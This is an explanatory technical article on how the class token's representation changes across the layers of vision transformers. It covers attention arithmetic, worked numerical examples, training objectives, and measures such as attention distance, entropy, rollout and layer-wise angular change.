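# How the class token's representation changes across the layers of a vision transformer

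## What the class token is and how each layer updates it

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and updates all the vectors together through a stack of layers. Most vision transformers also include an extra vector, called the class token or [CLS], that doesn't represent any one square. It starts out the same for every image, gathers information from the squares as it passes through the layers, and usually ends as the model's representation of the whole image. A classifier, for example, multiplies the final class token by a matrix to get one score per class, without using the other vectors.

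Before the first layer, the class token contains no information about the image, and after the last it contains enough to classify the image. What it contains in between, such as after layer 3 or layer 8 of 12, is much less obvious. The arithmetic of a single layer determines how information can reach the token, but not what the token contains at those intermediate layers.

### From pixels to tokens

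Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, set out the design that most later models follow. For example, the model cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and the same learned matrix, E, maps every patch to a vector of length D, the width of the model. This vector, called a patch token, keeps its place in the sequence through every layer, although its contents change.

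Attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information, does not depend on their order, so the model adds a learned position embedding to each patch token, one vector per grid cell. After training, neighbouring cells have similar position embeddings, and so do cells in the same row or column. Without these embeddings, the model has no information about how the patches are arranged. Yet when Dosovitskiy and colleagues left them out of a base-sized model, its accuracy on a test with five labelled examples per class fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%.

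The class token joins at this point. The model places a learned vector, $x_{\text{class}}$, in front of the patch tokens:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Here $x^i$ is the list of pixel values in patch $i$, and $N$ is the number of patches. The table of position embeddings, $E_{\text{pos}}$, has $N + 1$ rows, one for each patch and one for the class token, even though the class token has no position in the image. Neither the class token's row nor $x_{\text{class}}$ depends on the image, so their sum, which enters the first layer as the class token, is the same for every image.

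In this notation, $z_\ell^0$ is the class token after layer $\ell$, and $z_\ell^i$ is patch token $i$ after that layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built three model sizes: ViT-Base with 12 layers and width 768, ViT-Large with 24 layers and width 1,024, and ViT-Huge with 32 layers and width 1,280. In a name such as ViT-L/16, "L" stands for Large and "16" is the patch width in pixels.

### A borrowing from language models

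The class token comes from text processing. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) put a special [CLS] symbol at the start of every text sequence and used its final state to represent the sequence in classification tasks. During pre-training, a classifier used the [CLS] state to predict whether the second of two stretches of text really followed the first, as it did half the time. The final model was right 97 to 98% of the time. In a footnote, Devlin and colleagues warned that without further training on a target task the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation, because it was trained on next-sentence prediction. What the class token represents in a vision transformer also depends on the training task.

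Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the class token and the base and large model sizes from BERT because they wanted to stay as close as possible to the text design. They replaced BERT's next-sentence task with predicting image labels. Average pooling, which averages the final patch tokens instead of using a class token, worked about as well once they changed the learning rate.

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that, in this arrangement, the image enters only through the patch tokens and the training signal only through the class token. Attention has to connect the two for the model to learn anything.

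### One layer, step by step

A layer has two steps, attention and then a small network called an MLP. Each step computes an update and adds it to the token's current state.

Before attention, LayerNorm rescales every token separately:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that one vector's entries. The scale γ and shift β are learned vectors with one value per dimension, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

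Next, three learned matrices turn each normalised token into a query, a key and a value. The query of the class token determines which tokens it will draw on, the keys are what the query is compared with, and the values are what a token passes along. The comparison is a dot product, divided by the square root of the vectors' length d. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, explains the division by experience with longer vectors, where unscaled dot products did worse than a rival form of attention. A softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

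$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q_0 \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=0}^{N} \exp(q_0 \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The share $a_j$ is the attention weight that the class token gives to token $j$. Index 0 is the class token itself, so $a_0$ is the share of attention it gives to itself. The output is the sum of the values weighted by these shares.

A real layer runs this procedure several times in parallel, in separate attention heads with their own matrices. ViT-Base has 12 heads, each working with vectors of length 64. An output matrix $W_O$ maps the heads' results back to the full width, and the slice $W_O^h$ does this for head $h$. The whole update of the class token is then

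$$\tilde z_\ell^0 = z_{\ell-1}^0 + \sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{N} a_j^h v_j^h\Big) W_O^h$$

$$z_\ell^0 = \tilde z_\ell^0 + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde z_\ell^0)\big)$$

The first term on the right of each line is the skip connection, which carries the old state forward unchanged. The MLP expands the vector to four times its width, applies GELU, and shrinks it back to its original width. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. After the last layer, one more LayerNorm gives the image representation.

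The final class token is therefore the constant starting vector plus two additions per layer, or 24 in ViT-Base. The MLP works on one token at a time and cannot move information from the patches to the class token, so all the image information in the class token has come in through attention, in this layer or an earlier one.

In the first layer, the class token is the same for every image, so a trained model compares the same class-token query with every image's patches. Each patch's value in this layer depends only on that patch and its position. From the second layer on, the patch tokens have already exchanged information, so a high attention weight on one patch token can also bring in information from other patches.

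All the matrices above update the class token and the patch tokens with the same weights. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that trained models still separate the two kinds of token. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, over 1,000 images. The LayerNorm before attention reduced the similarity between the class token and the patches to nearly zero, and below zero in some models, while the patches stayed similar to one another. Some dimensions have large values in only one kind of token, so a shared scale on those dimensions affects only that kind.

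### The update in numbers

An example with two-dimensional vectors and one attention head is small enough to follow by hand. Let the class token be (1, 0) and let three patches, A, B and C, be (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2). The example omits LayerNorm because, without its learned scale and shift, it would turn almost any pair of numbers into (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The query and key matrices leave a vector unchanged, so the class token's query is (1, 0). The value matrix swaps a vector's two entries.

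| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.151 | (0, 1) |
| Patch A | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.121 | 8.342 | 0.623 | (1, 3) |
| Patch B | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.151 | (2, 1) |
| Patch C | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.075 | (2, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 13.398, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is

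0.151 × (0, 1) + 0.623 × (1, 3) + 0.151 × (2, 1) + 0.075 × (2, 0) = (1.075, 2.171).

The output matrix also leaves its input alone in this example, so the skip connection gives (1, 0) + (1.075, 2.171) = (2.075, 2.171).

The MLP in this example has two hidden units instead of the usual eight for this width. The first unit adds the class token's two entries and gets 4.246. The second subtracts three times the second entry from the first and gets −4.438. GELU keeps the 4.246 and reduces the −4.438 to almost zero. If the first unit adds 0.2 times its value to the first dimension and −0.1 times its value to the second, the MLP contributes (0.849, −0.425). Adding this to the class token gives (2.924, 1.746).

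Patch A supplied most of the change because its key matched the query best. If patch A had been (3, 5), its score would still have been 3 and all four attention weights would have stayed the same, but its value would have been (5, 3) and the attention output would have been (3.567, 2.171). A map of attention weights therefore shows where the class token drew from, but not what it received.

The same matrices produce quite different attention weights for patch C. Its query is (0, 2), so its weights are 0.434 each for itself and patch B, 0.106 for patch A, and only 0.026 for the class token.

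### What training asks of the token

The loss, which is the error that training is meant to reduce, determines what the final class token should contain, because the architecture doesn't specify it. The main training methods differ in where they apply the loss.

In supervised training, the loss compares the label predicted from the class token with the true label. The original ViT models were trained this way, the best of them on about 300 million labelled images. DeiT, a model family from Touvron and colleagues, kept the architecture but needed only ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs.

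CLIP trains on captions instead of labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million image-text pairs. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the method compares every image in a batch with every text and makes the matching pairs more similar than the mismatched ones. When the image encoder is a vision transformer, the loss uses the class token to represent the image.

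DINO uses neither labels nor text. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a student network to match the output of a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, and the student receives those plus several small ones, so the student's class token for a small part of the image has to agree with the teacher's for most of it. The default is eight small crops, according to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026).

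Its successor, described in *DINOv2* (2023), keeps that loss on the class token and adds one on the patches. The student receives an image with some patches masked and is trained to match the teacher's tokens at those positions. This extra loss mainly improved the patch tokens, not the class token. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet dropped only from 85.8% to 85.3%, while a score for labelling every region of an image dropped from 47.1 to 44.2.

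Masked reconstruction applies its loss only to patches. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues removed 75% of the patches and trained their model, MAE, to restore the missing pixels. They appended an "auxiliary dummy token" so that later classifiers would have a class token. *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) masks about 40% of the patches and predicts a code for each from a vocabulary of 8,192. It also prepends a special token, but applies no loss to it and classifies by average pooling. A follow-up, *BEiT v2* (2022), added pre-training for the class token and called earlier versions of the token "untrained".

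In MAE and BEiT, the class token still gets some indirect training. The patch tokens draw on it through attention, so the reconstruction error can turn it into whatever helps to fill in missing patches. In BEiT, this influence doesn't extend to the class token's final state, which nothing uses during pre-training. The last layer updates the token only because it applies the same weights to every token. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) raises the question of what such a token represents and whether it is the right summary to use.

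An experiment by Touvron and colleagues shows how strongly the loss shapes the class token. They gave a model two class tokens with different random starting values and the same target label. During training the two converged to almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, and the second added nothing to accuracy. They then gave the second token a similar but not identical target, the label predicted by another network. This time the two learned starting vectors stayed nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.06, but the tokens grew more alike layer by layer, reaching 0.93 at the last layer.

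### The three-stage account

In a common account, the class token's representation changes in three stages. In the early layers, it summarises local patch content, such as edges, colours and textures. In the middle layers, it draws on more of the image and begins to reflect semantic content, such as objects and categories. In the late layers, it settles into a global representation fitted to the task the model was trained for.

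Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that attention between patches spans longer distances in deeper layers, although some heads reach across most of the image even in the lowest layers. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, passed the class token's intermediate states through the model's final classifier and found that the correct class ranked higher as depth increased. Kaiming He and colleagues argue that the last layers of a reconstruction model specialise in reconstruction. Using a deeper decoder, which takes over some of the reconstruction, raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder's output from 65.5% to 73.5%.

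Still, none of these results tests the account as a whole, and as it stands it is a hypothesis that bundles together three claims.

The claim about early layers is that the class token holds simple information taken from small areas of the image. Simple information can also come from the whole image, as with an average colour over all 196 patches.

According to the claim about the middle layers, the class token draws on more of the image as it gains information about categories. It could instead draw on the whole image from the start and gain category information only later, or it could get the category from one informative patch and never draw on much more of the image.

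The claim about late layers is that the training task shapes the class token's final state more than its earlier ones. This could be true even if the first two claims were false, since a token with no local stage may still change sharply near the output. The claim also depends on what the token is trained to do. In a supervised model it is trained to predict labels, and in CLIP to match an image with its caption, but MAE and BEiT apply their losses only to patches, so the claim has no obvious meaning for them before fine-tuning.

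## What "local" and "global" mean for a token that has no place in the image

In the three-stage account, the class token starts "local" and becomes "global". But researchers use these words for at least three different properties, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others. The usual measures of local and global attention also don't apply to the class token, because they depend on a token's position in the image and the class token has none.

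### Three meanings of "local"

Spatial reach is how much of the image a token's information comes from, which may be one patch, a few neighbouring patches or the entire image. Level of content is the kind of information. Colours, edges and textures are low-level, while objects and categories are high-level. Scope is whether the information describes one region or the whole image.

| Information in a token | Reach | Content | Scope |
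|---|---|---|---|
| The texture of the top-left patch | One patch | Low-level | One region |
| The overall brightness of the photograph | Whole image | Low-level | Whole image |
| "A photograph of a dog", worked out from one patch showing its face | One patch | High-level | Whole image |
| "This wheel belongs to a bus", worked out from the rest of the vehicle | Many patches | High-level | One region |

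Only the first row is local in every sense. Brightness is simple information, but computing it requires every patch. By contrast, the single patch showing the dog's face is enough to label the whole image.

### Attention distance and receptive fields

Most of the evidence on reach comes from mean attention distance, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced for vision transformers. For one head, it is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention:

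$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that patch $i$ gives patch $j$, rescaled so that the weights over the patches add up to 1. Suppose a patch gives 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to a neighbour 16 pixels away and 0.2 to a patch 160 pixels away. Its mean distance is 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 160 = 36.8 pixels, although it attends to nothing at that distance. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches has a mean distance of about 117 pixels.

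Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged this distance over 5,000 images. In the two lowest layers, some heads attended mostly to nearby patches and others attended across the image. In the two highest layers, all heads were global. The early layers of a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, can only combine neighbouring pixels.

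The local heads in the low layers depended on the training data. The models that had them were trained on about 300 million images. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 only on ImageNet, which is far smaller, the low layers didn't learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate. The researchers suggested that using local information early may be important for good performance.

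Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, complicate that suggestion. They trained a small 8-layer model on datasets of 50,000 or 100,000 images and measured distance as a fraction of the image diagonal. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, the most local head had a distance of 0.316. Adding CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, reduced this to 0.021 and raised accuracy from 48.5% to 55.1%. AutoAugment, a set of automatic image distortions, raised accuracy to 55.2%, but the most local head's distance fell only to 0.254. So in this model, local heads weren't necessary for the gain, though each result comes from a single training run.

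How far a head attends has some bearing on what it outputs. Raghu and colleagues grouped first-layer heads from most local to most global and compared each group's output with the early layers of ResNet, a convolutional network. The more global the heads were, the less their output resembled that of ResNet's early layers.

Attention distance covers one layer at a time, so Raghu and colleagues also measured effective receptive fields, which include the effects of all earlier layers. They took the patch token at the centre of the image and calculated how strongly its state responds to a tiny change in each input pixel, averaging the absolute values over 32 images. The receptive fields were already larger than ResNet's in the low layers, and they became much more global about halfway through the network.

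The centre token still depended heavily on its own patch, even though all heads in the highest layers are global. This is because the skip connection carries the patch's information forward at every layer. When Raghu and colleagues measured the attention output before adding back the skip connection, the dependence on the centre patch was far weaker.

The class token does not start with information from an image patch to carry through the layers, so we can infer little about its receptive field from that of a patch token.

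### Measuring a token without a position

Attention distance needs a position $p_i$ for the token that attends, and the class token has none. If we placed it at the centre of the image, the distance would only measure how far from the centre the attended patches lie. Santiago Toledo and Martínez leave the class token out for this reason. *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* (2021) also leaves it out, and its finding that attention becomes longer and more spread out with depth in a small ViT applies only to patch tokens.

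A head that is local for patches is not necessarily local for the class token. The head applies the same matrices to both, but the class token has a different query and no neighbouring patches.

A common replacement is entropy, which measures how evenly the class token spreads its attention and doesn't require a position. Let $p_j$ now be the share of the class token's patch attention that goes to patch $j$, leaving out what it gives itself. Then

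$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy $H$ is 0 if one patch gets all the attention and $\ln N$ if all $N$ patches get equal attention. Dividing $H$ by $\ln N$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The exponential, $e^H$, is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of patches, which is 10 for a token that attends equally to 10 patches and no others.

For a concentrated pattern, let 4 of 196 patches share 90% of the attention equally and the other 192 share the remaining 10%. Each of the four gets 0.225 and each of the others about 0.00052, so

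H = −4 × 0.225 × ln 0.225 − 192 × 0.00052 × ln 0.00052 ≈ 1.342 + 0.756 = 2.098.

In one example of a spread pattern, half the patches each get twice as much weight as each patch in the other half. The weights are 2/294 and 1/294, and the entropy is 5.221.

| Pattern | Entropy | Divided by ln 196 | Effective number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 patches share 90% | 2.098 | 0.40 | 8.2 |
| Half the patches get double weight | 5.221 | 0.99 | 185 |

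In the second pattern, two-thirds of the attention goes to half the image, perhaps the half with the object in it, yet the scaled entropy is still almost 1, so a high value doesn't rule out a clear preference. Entropy also doesn't depend on where the patches are, so it is the same whether the four favoured patches are next to each other or in the four corners. Distinguishing these cases requires an attention map, which shows each patch's weight at its position in the image.

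It also matters whether the entropy is calculated before or after averaging the heads. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, did both for the last layer of a 24-layer ViT-L/16 trained with the DINOv2 method. The scaled entropy of a single head averaged 0.884, equivalent to about 106 of 196 patches. The entropy of the heads' averaged attention was 0.927, or about 133 patches. In a second model, which they trained to make different heads focus on different regions, the single-head average was only 0.749, or about 52 patches, but the entropy of the averaged attention was almost the same as before, at 0.917. Studies that average the heads first, as *Balancing Saliency and Coverage* (2026) does for the second-to-last layer, can't detect this kind of specialisation.

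The entropy of the class token's attention also depends on image resolution. In *Spread Too Thin*, Bruce (2026) enlarged the images given to six public vision transformers from 224 to 896 pixels a side, which produced 16 times as many patches. At every depth, the entropy rose by almost exactly as much as the logarithm of the patch count, so the effective number of patches also grew about 16-fold.

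Most of that increase doesn't necessarily mean that the token draws on more of the image. As Bruce points out, replacing every patch with k identical copies raises the entropy by ln k, while each region keeps the same total weight. Dividing by ln N doesn't remove this effect. With 16 copies of every patch, the concentrated pattern above would rise from 0.40 to 0.61 on the scaled measure, though the attention would go to the same regions. Entropies are therefore best compared between layers of one model at one resolution.

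### Where the class token attends at each depth

*HERO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the class token's attention maps between layers in CLIP and found two groups. In the 24-layer model, the maps in layers 1 to 12 resembled one another, as did those in layers 13 to 24, but the two groups had much less in common. The 12-layer model had the same division between layers 6 and 7. If the class token broadened its view with depth, we would instead expect its maps to start small and grow.

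Li and colleagues then looked at the 24-layer model's maps for two images. In the first few layers, attention was broad and noisy and often fell on textures and background such as sky or water. It settled on the main objects by layer 4 for a picture of a ship and by layer 9 for a busy street. Towards the middle layers it spread out again, then collapsed onto a few background patches. It stayed there until the end, though it loosened slightly in the final layers.

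The division into two groups is based on a whole benchmark of images, but the finer sequence comes from only two images. Parts of this sequence also appear in other models. *Rényi Entropy* (2026) shows that the class token's attention in ViT-Base is also messy in the first four layers, often falling on the background and the image edges. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) tracked a 24-layer DINOv2 model on 100 images and found that the class token began to concentrate on a few background patches at around layers 18 to 20.

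If we count only direct attention, CLIP's class token draws on a wider area of the image in its first layers than in most of its later ones. None of these maps starts with one small region and widens from there. The broad attention in the early layers has a different explanation from the narrow attention in the later ones.

### Why an early summary can cover the whole image

The class token's first query is the same for every image, so each head in the first layer scores every patch against one fixed pattern, such as "blue" or "near the centre". The head then averages the patches' values, giving more weight to patches with higher scores.

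Suppose a head's query matches blue patches, so that they score 2 and all others score 0. In a photograph where 60 of the 196 patches are blue sky, and leaving out the class token's own small share, the blue patches receive

60e² / (60e² + 136) = 443.3 / 579.3 ≈ 77%

of the attention. The effective number of patches is about 125. The resulting update consists mostly of information about blue patches, so its content is low-level, but it comes from more than half the image. If the keys and values ignored position, shuffling the patches wouldn't change the update at all.

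An early "local summary" could plausibly be a mixture of simple content from many places. Such a mixture would fit the first stage of the common account in level of content, but not in reach or scope.

The architecture also allows the opposite. If one patch scored 10 and the other 195 scored 0, that patch would get 99% of the class token's attention. A head can also favour a fixed part of the image, because position embeddings help determine the keys. Only measurement can show whether a trained model does any of this. The early maps from CLIP and ViT-Base suggest the mixture, although they show only the attention weights, not the information the class token received.

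In a standard vision transformer, the class token's first update contains low-level information because the patch tokens are still unprocessed, not because the query is fixed. CaiT, the design in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021), adds the class token only after the patch tokens have passed through their own stack of layers. The class token's first query is still the same for every image, but the patch tokens have already exchanged information, so its first update can include information about objects.

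### Indirect reach and attention rollout

Patch tokens exchange information in every layer, so by layer 10 a class token that attends to a single patch token could be receiving information from the entire image. This is one reason the late collapse in CLIP needn't mean that the class token has become local. The background patches it ends up attending to may carry information about the whole image.

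Some of that information may have come from the class token. Ma and colleagues found that in DINOv2, the background patches that later dominate the class token's attention first attend strongly to the class token. Up to 0.40 of their attention went to it at layer 15 of 24, a few layers before the class token began to concentrate on them. Information can therefore pass from the class token to an empty background patch and back, and an attention map of the last layer would show only that patch.

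Attention rollout is an attempt to trace such paths back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it for language models. It averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer, mixes in the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 \bar A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R_\ell = \hat A_\ell R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

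Each row of $\bar A_\ell$ holds one token's averaged attention weights, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection. After the last layer, the class token's row of $R$ estimates how much of the token's representation comes from each input patch.

In a two-layer example with patches A and B, the class token in layer 1 gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to each patch, while patch A divides its attention equally between itself and B. In layer 2, the class token gives 0.2 to itself, 0.8 to A and nothing to B. After the mixing step, its layer 2 row is 0.6 for itself, 0.4 for A and 0 for B. With the same mixing in layer 1, B accounts for 0.2 of the class token's state after that layer and 0.25 of patch A's. Rollout therefore assigns B a share of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.22, even though the class token gives B no attention in layer 2.

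Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a 6-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time to rank the words by importance, then compared that ranking with the [CLS] token's attention. At the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage nearly disappeared in a larger model that judges the sentiment of a text. In that test, they measured importance with gradients instead, and the correlation was 0.09 for ordinary attention and 0.13 for rollout.

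Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout to draw their attention maps for ViT-L/16, and it remains a common choice for images. But it relies on several assumptions that a real layer breaks:

- It gives the skip connection and the attention update equal shares in every layer. In the worked example of the previous section, the attention update was more than twice as long as the class token's old state.
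- It uses the attention weights and ignores the values, so it can't register a change in what a patch passes along.
- It leaves out the MLP, and averaging the heads hides any that specialise.
- Its shares are never negative, so two contributions that cancel each other out in the model both count as reach.

For these reasons, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention could pass information along, not as an exact account of how the tokens' states change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout isn't specific to a class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it gives the same map whichever animal the model names.

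Even a perfect version of rollout would measure only which parts of the image the class token draws on, not what information it holds about them. A class token that held the image's average brightness and one that held a full list of its objects could have the same rollout map.

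## How much the class token changes at each layer

An attention map shows which patches the class token draws on, but not how much the token changes as a result. An update can leave the token almost unchanged or nearly replace it. Measuring this change doesn't require a token to have a position in the image, so the class token can be compared directly with the patch tokens.

### The old state against the update

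Raghu and colleagues compared the length of the state that the skip connection carries forward, $z$, with the length of the update that attention or the MLP adds to it, $f(z)$:

$$r = \frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert f(z) \rVert}$$

A ratio of 10 means the update is a tenth as long as the old state, and a ratio below 1 means the update is longer than the old state. In the first section's worked example, the class token's ratio was 1/2.42 = 0.41 for attention and 3.00/0.95 = 3.2 for the MLP.

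In ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the skip connection carried most of the class token forward through roughly the first half of the 12 layers, while the patch tokens received large updates. In the remaining layers, the class token received the large updates and the patch tokens changed little. This fits the model's design, because the classifier uses only the class token. A change to a patch token can affect the prediction only if the class token uses it in a later layer, so the last layer's changes to the patch tokens have no effect.

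Raghu and colleagues saw the same reversal in ViT-B/32. The class token hardly changed in the first few layers, then changed rapidly in the later layers, mostly through their MLPs.

The ratio doesn't measure direction. An update half as long as the old state turns that state by 27 degrees when the two are at right angles and by 30 degrees at most. An update that points the same way as the state only makes the state longer.

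A large MLP update also needn't contain much information about the image. The final class token is a sum of updates, and in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) replaced the MLPs' part of that sum with its average over ImageNet, making it the same for every image. They did this in three CLIP models, and accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. The test covers only what the MLPs add directly to the output, not their effect on what later attention heads compute, and Raghu and colleagues didn't measure the ratio in CLIP. Still, we can't infer from the size of the MLP updates that they supply most of the image-specific content.

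### The late turn in DINOv2

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, measured direction instead. In DINOv2, token states grow longer with depth, so they divided each state by its length to get a direction, $\hat x_\ell$, and calculated two quantities at every layer:

$$\gamma_\ell = \hat x_\ell \cdot \hat x_L, \qquad s_\ell = \arccos(\hat x_\ell \cdot \hat x_{\ell+1})$$

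The cosine $\gamma_\ell$ measures how close the token is to its final direction. The angular speed $s_\ell$ is the angle it turns in one layer.

The experiment used 10,000 ImageNet images and DINOv2-Giant, a 40-layer model with four register tokens. These are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any patch and aren't part of the readout. The register tokens changed direction slowly throughout and approached their final direction first, followed by the patch tokens. The class token changed direction sharply in the late layers and reached its final direction only near the end.

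For all three kinds of token, the cosine $\gamma_\ell$ followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off near 1, which Jacobs and colleagues interpret as convergence on a stable direction. But $\gamma_\ell$ equals 1 at the last layer by definition, and the model ends at layer 40, so the curve can't show whether the direction would have remained stable in further layers. The timing of the rise is more informative. Stronger evidence of convergence is that the paths of images from five ImageNet classes ended in compact regions that differed by class.

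Jacobs and colleagues also added random noise to a token at one layer and compared its final direction with and without the noise. On average, the disturbed path bent back towards the original. Noise added at later layers had less effect on the final direction of patch tokens but more effect on that of the class token. The effect on the class token grew even though states get longer with depth, which makes the same amount of noise a smaller fraction of a later state. They attribute this growth to the class token gathering global information near the output. Because the noise had no particular meaning, the test measures the stability of the token's direction, not of any specific content.

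CLIP also shows a late change. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) reports that in CLIP's ViT-B/16, the class token's state after the last layer is unlike its state after any earlier layer, but its keys have a consistent similarity across all layers. The amount of change therefore depends on which of the token's vectors we compare. The LayerNorm before attention also alters the comparison, and Marouani and colleagues found that it separates class and patch tokens.

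### A component that every image shares

The norm ratio and the angle do not distinguish changes that depend on the image from changes that are the same for every image. This distinction matters especially for the class token, because it enters the first layer as the same vector for every image.

Suppose that the average class token over many images has length 10 at some layer, and that one image's token differs from it by a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. In the next layer, the average stays the same, but a new vector of the same length, at right angles to both, replaces the image-specific part. The cosine between the image's two states is then

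$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 0}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{100}{101} = 0.990$$

This is an angle of only 8 degrees, although everything specific to the image has turned by 90. In the opposite case, the shared part turns by 90 degrees and the image-specific part stays as it was. Subtracting each layer's own average before taking the cosine tells the two cases apart:

| Change between two layers | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting the average |
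|---|---|---|
| Only the image-specific part turns | 0.990 | 0 |
| Only the shared part turns | 0.010 | 1 |

The shared component also hides differences between images. In this example, the cosine similarity between two images is 0.990 when their image-specific parts are unrelated, and 0.980 even when those parts are exactly opposite.

In real models, the shared component is usually smaller than that. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that the average image embedding of CLIP's ViT-B/32 is 0.94 times as long as the typical deviation from it. Two images with unrelated deviations would then have a cosine of about 0.94² / (0.94² + 1) = 0.47. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives a lower cosine for CLIP embeddings, around 0.3, which dropped to zero after subtracting the average.

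The size of the shared component differs between models and can change with depth. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports low average cosines at every layer of a vision transformer. In the language model GPT-2, the shared component becomes more dominant with depth. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far the average states of different words lie from their common centre. The typical distance is about 0.8 times the centre's length in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the last layer. That would raise the cosine between unrelated words from about 0.61 to 0.92.

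Jacobs and colleagues didn't subtract an average before measuring angular speed, so the late turn in DINOv2 could be much the same for every image. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports a test that makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The test replaces a layer's contribution to the output with its average over a dataset, which keeps any shared turn but removes whatever is specific to the image. Replacing the last few layers' contributions quickly reduced the accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 to zero. In models trained on ImageNet, accuracy declined more gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were replaced. DINOv2's late updates therefore contain image-specific content that a classifier needs, but we still don't know how much of the turn is common to all images.

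### Do the layers fall into phases?

Angular speed in DINOv2 also changes abruptly at certain depths, and Jacobs and colleagues argue that these depths are boundaries between phases of computation. To find the boundaries, they used cosine similarity to compare every token's state after each layer with its state after every other layer. They then split the network into k groups of consecutive layers to maximize similarity within groups, a procedure they call max-cut. A group's score is the average of its layer-by-layer similarity table, including each layer's similarity of 1 with itself.

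In an example with four layers, layers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do layers 3 and 4, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.3. A cut after layer 2 gives two groups that score 0.95 each, or 1.90 in total. A cut after layer 1 gives groups that score 1 and 0.67, or 1.67 in total, so the procedure cuts after layer 2.

With two groups, the 12 layers of DINOv2-Base divided into layers 1 to 7 and 8 to 12. With three, the second group split into layers 8 to 10 and 11 to 12. With four, the first group also split, into layers 1 to 4 and 5 to 7.

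The procedure returns however many groups the researchers choose, so it would produce groups even if the token changed direction at a constant rate. The class token may also have little effect on where the boundaries fall. This model represents an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 patch tokens, four registers and one class token, so the class token has 1/261 of the weight if all tokens count equally.

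Jacobs and colleagues therefore tested whether layers in a group do similar work. Replacing a layer with another from its own group mostly preserved accuracy, but replacing it with one from a different group made accuracy collapse. Layers in the same group are also closer together, which may explain part of the difference.

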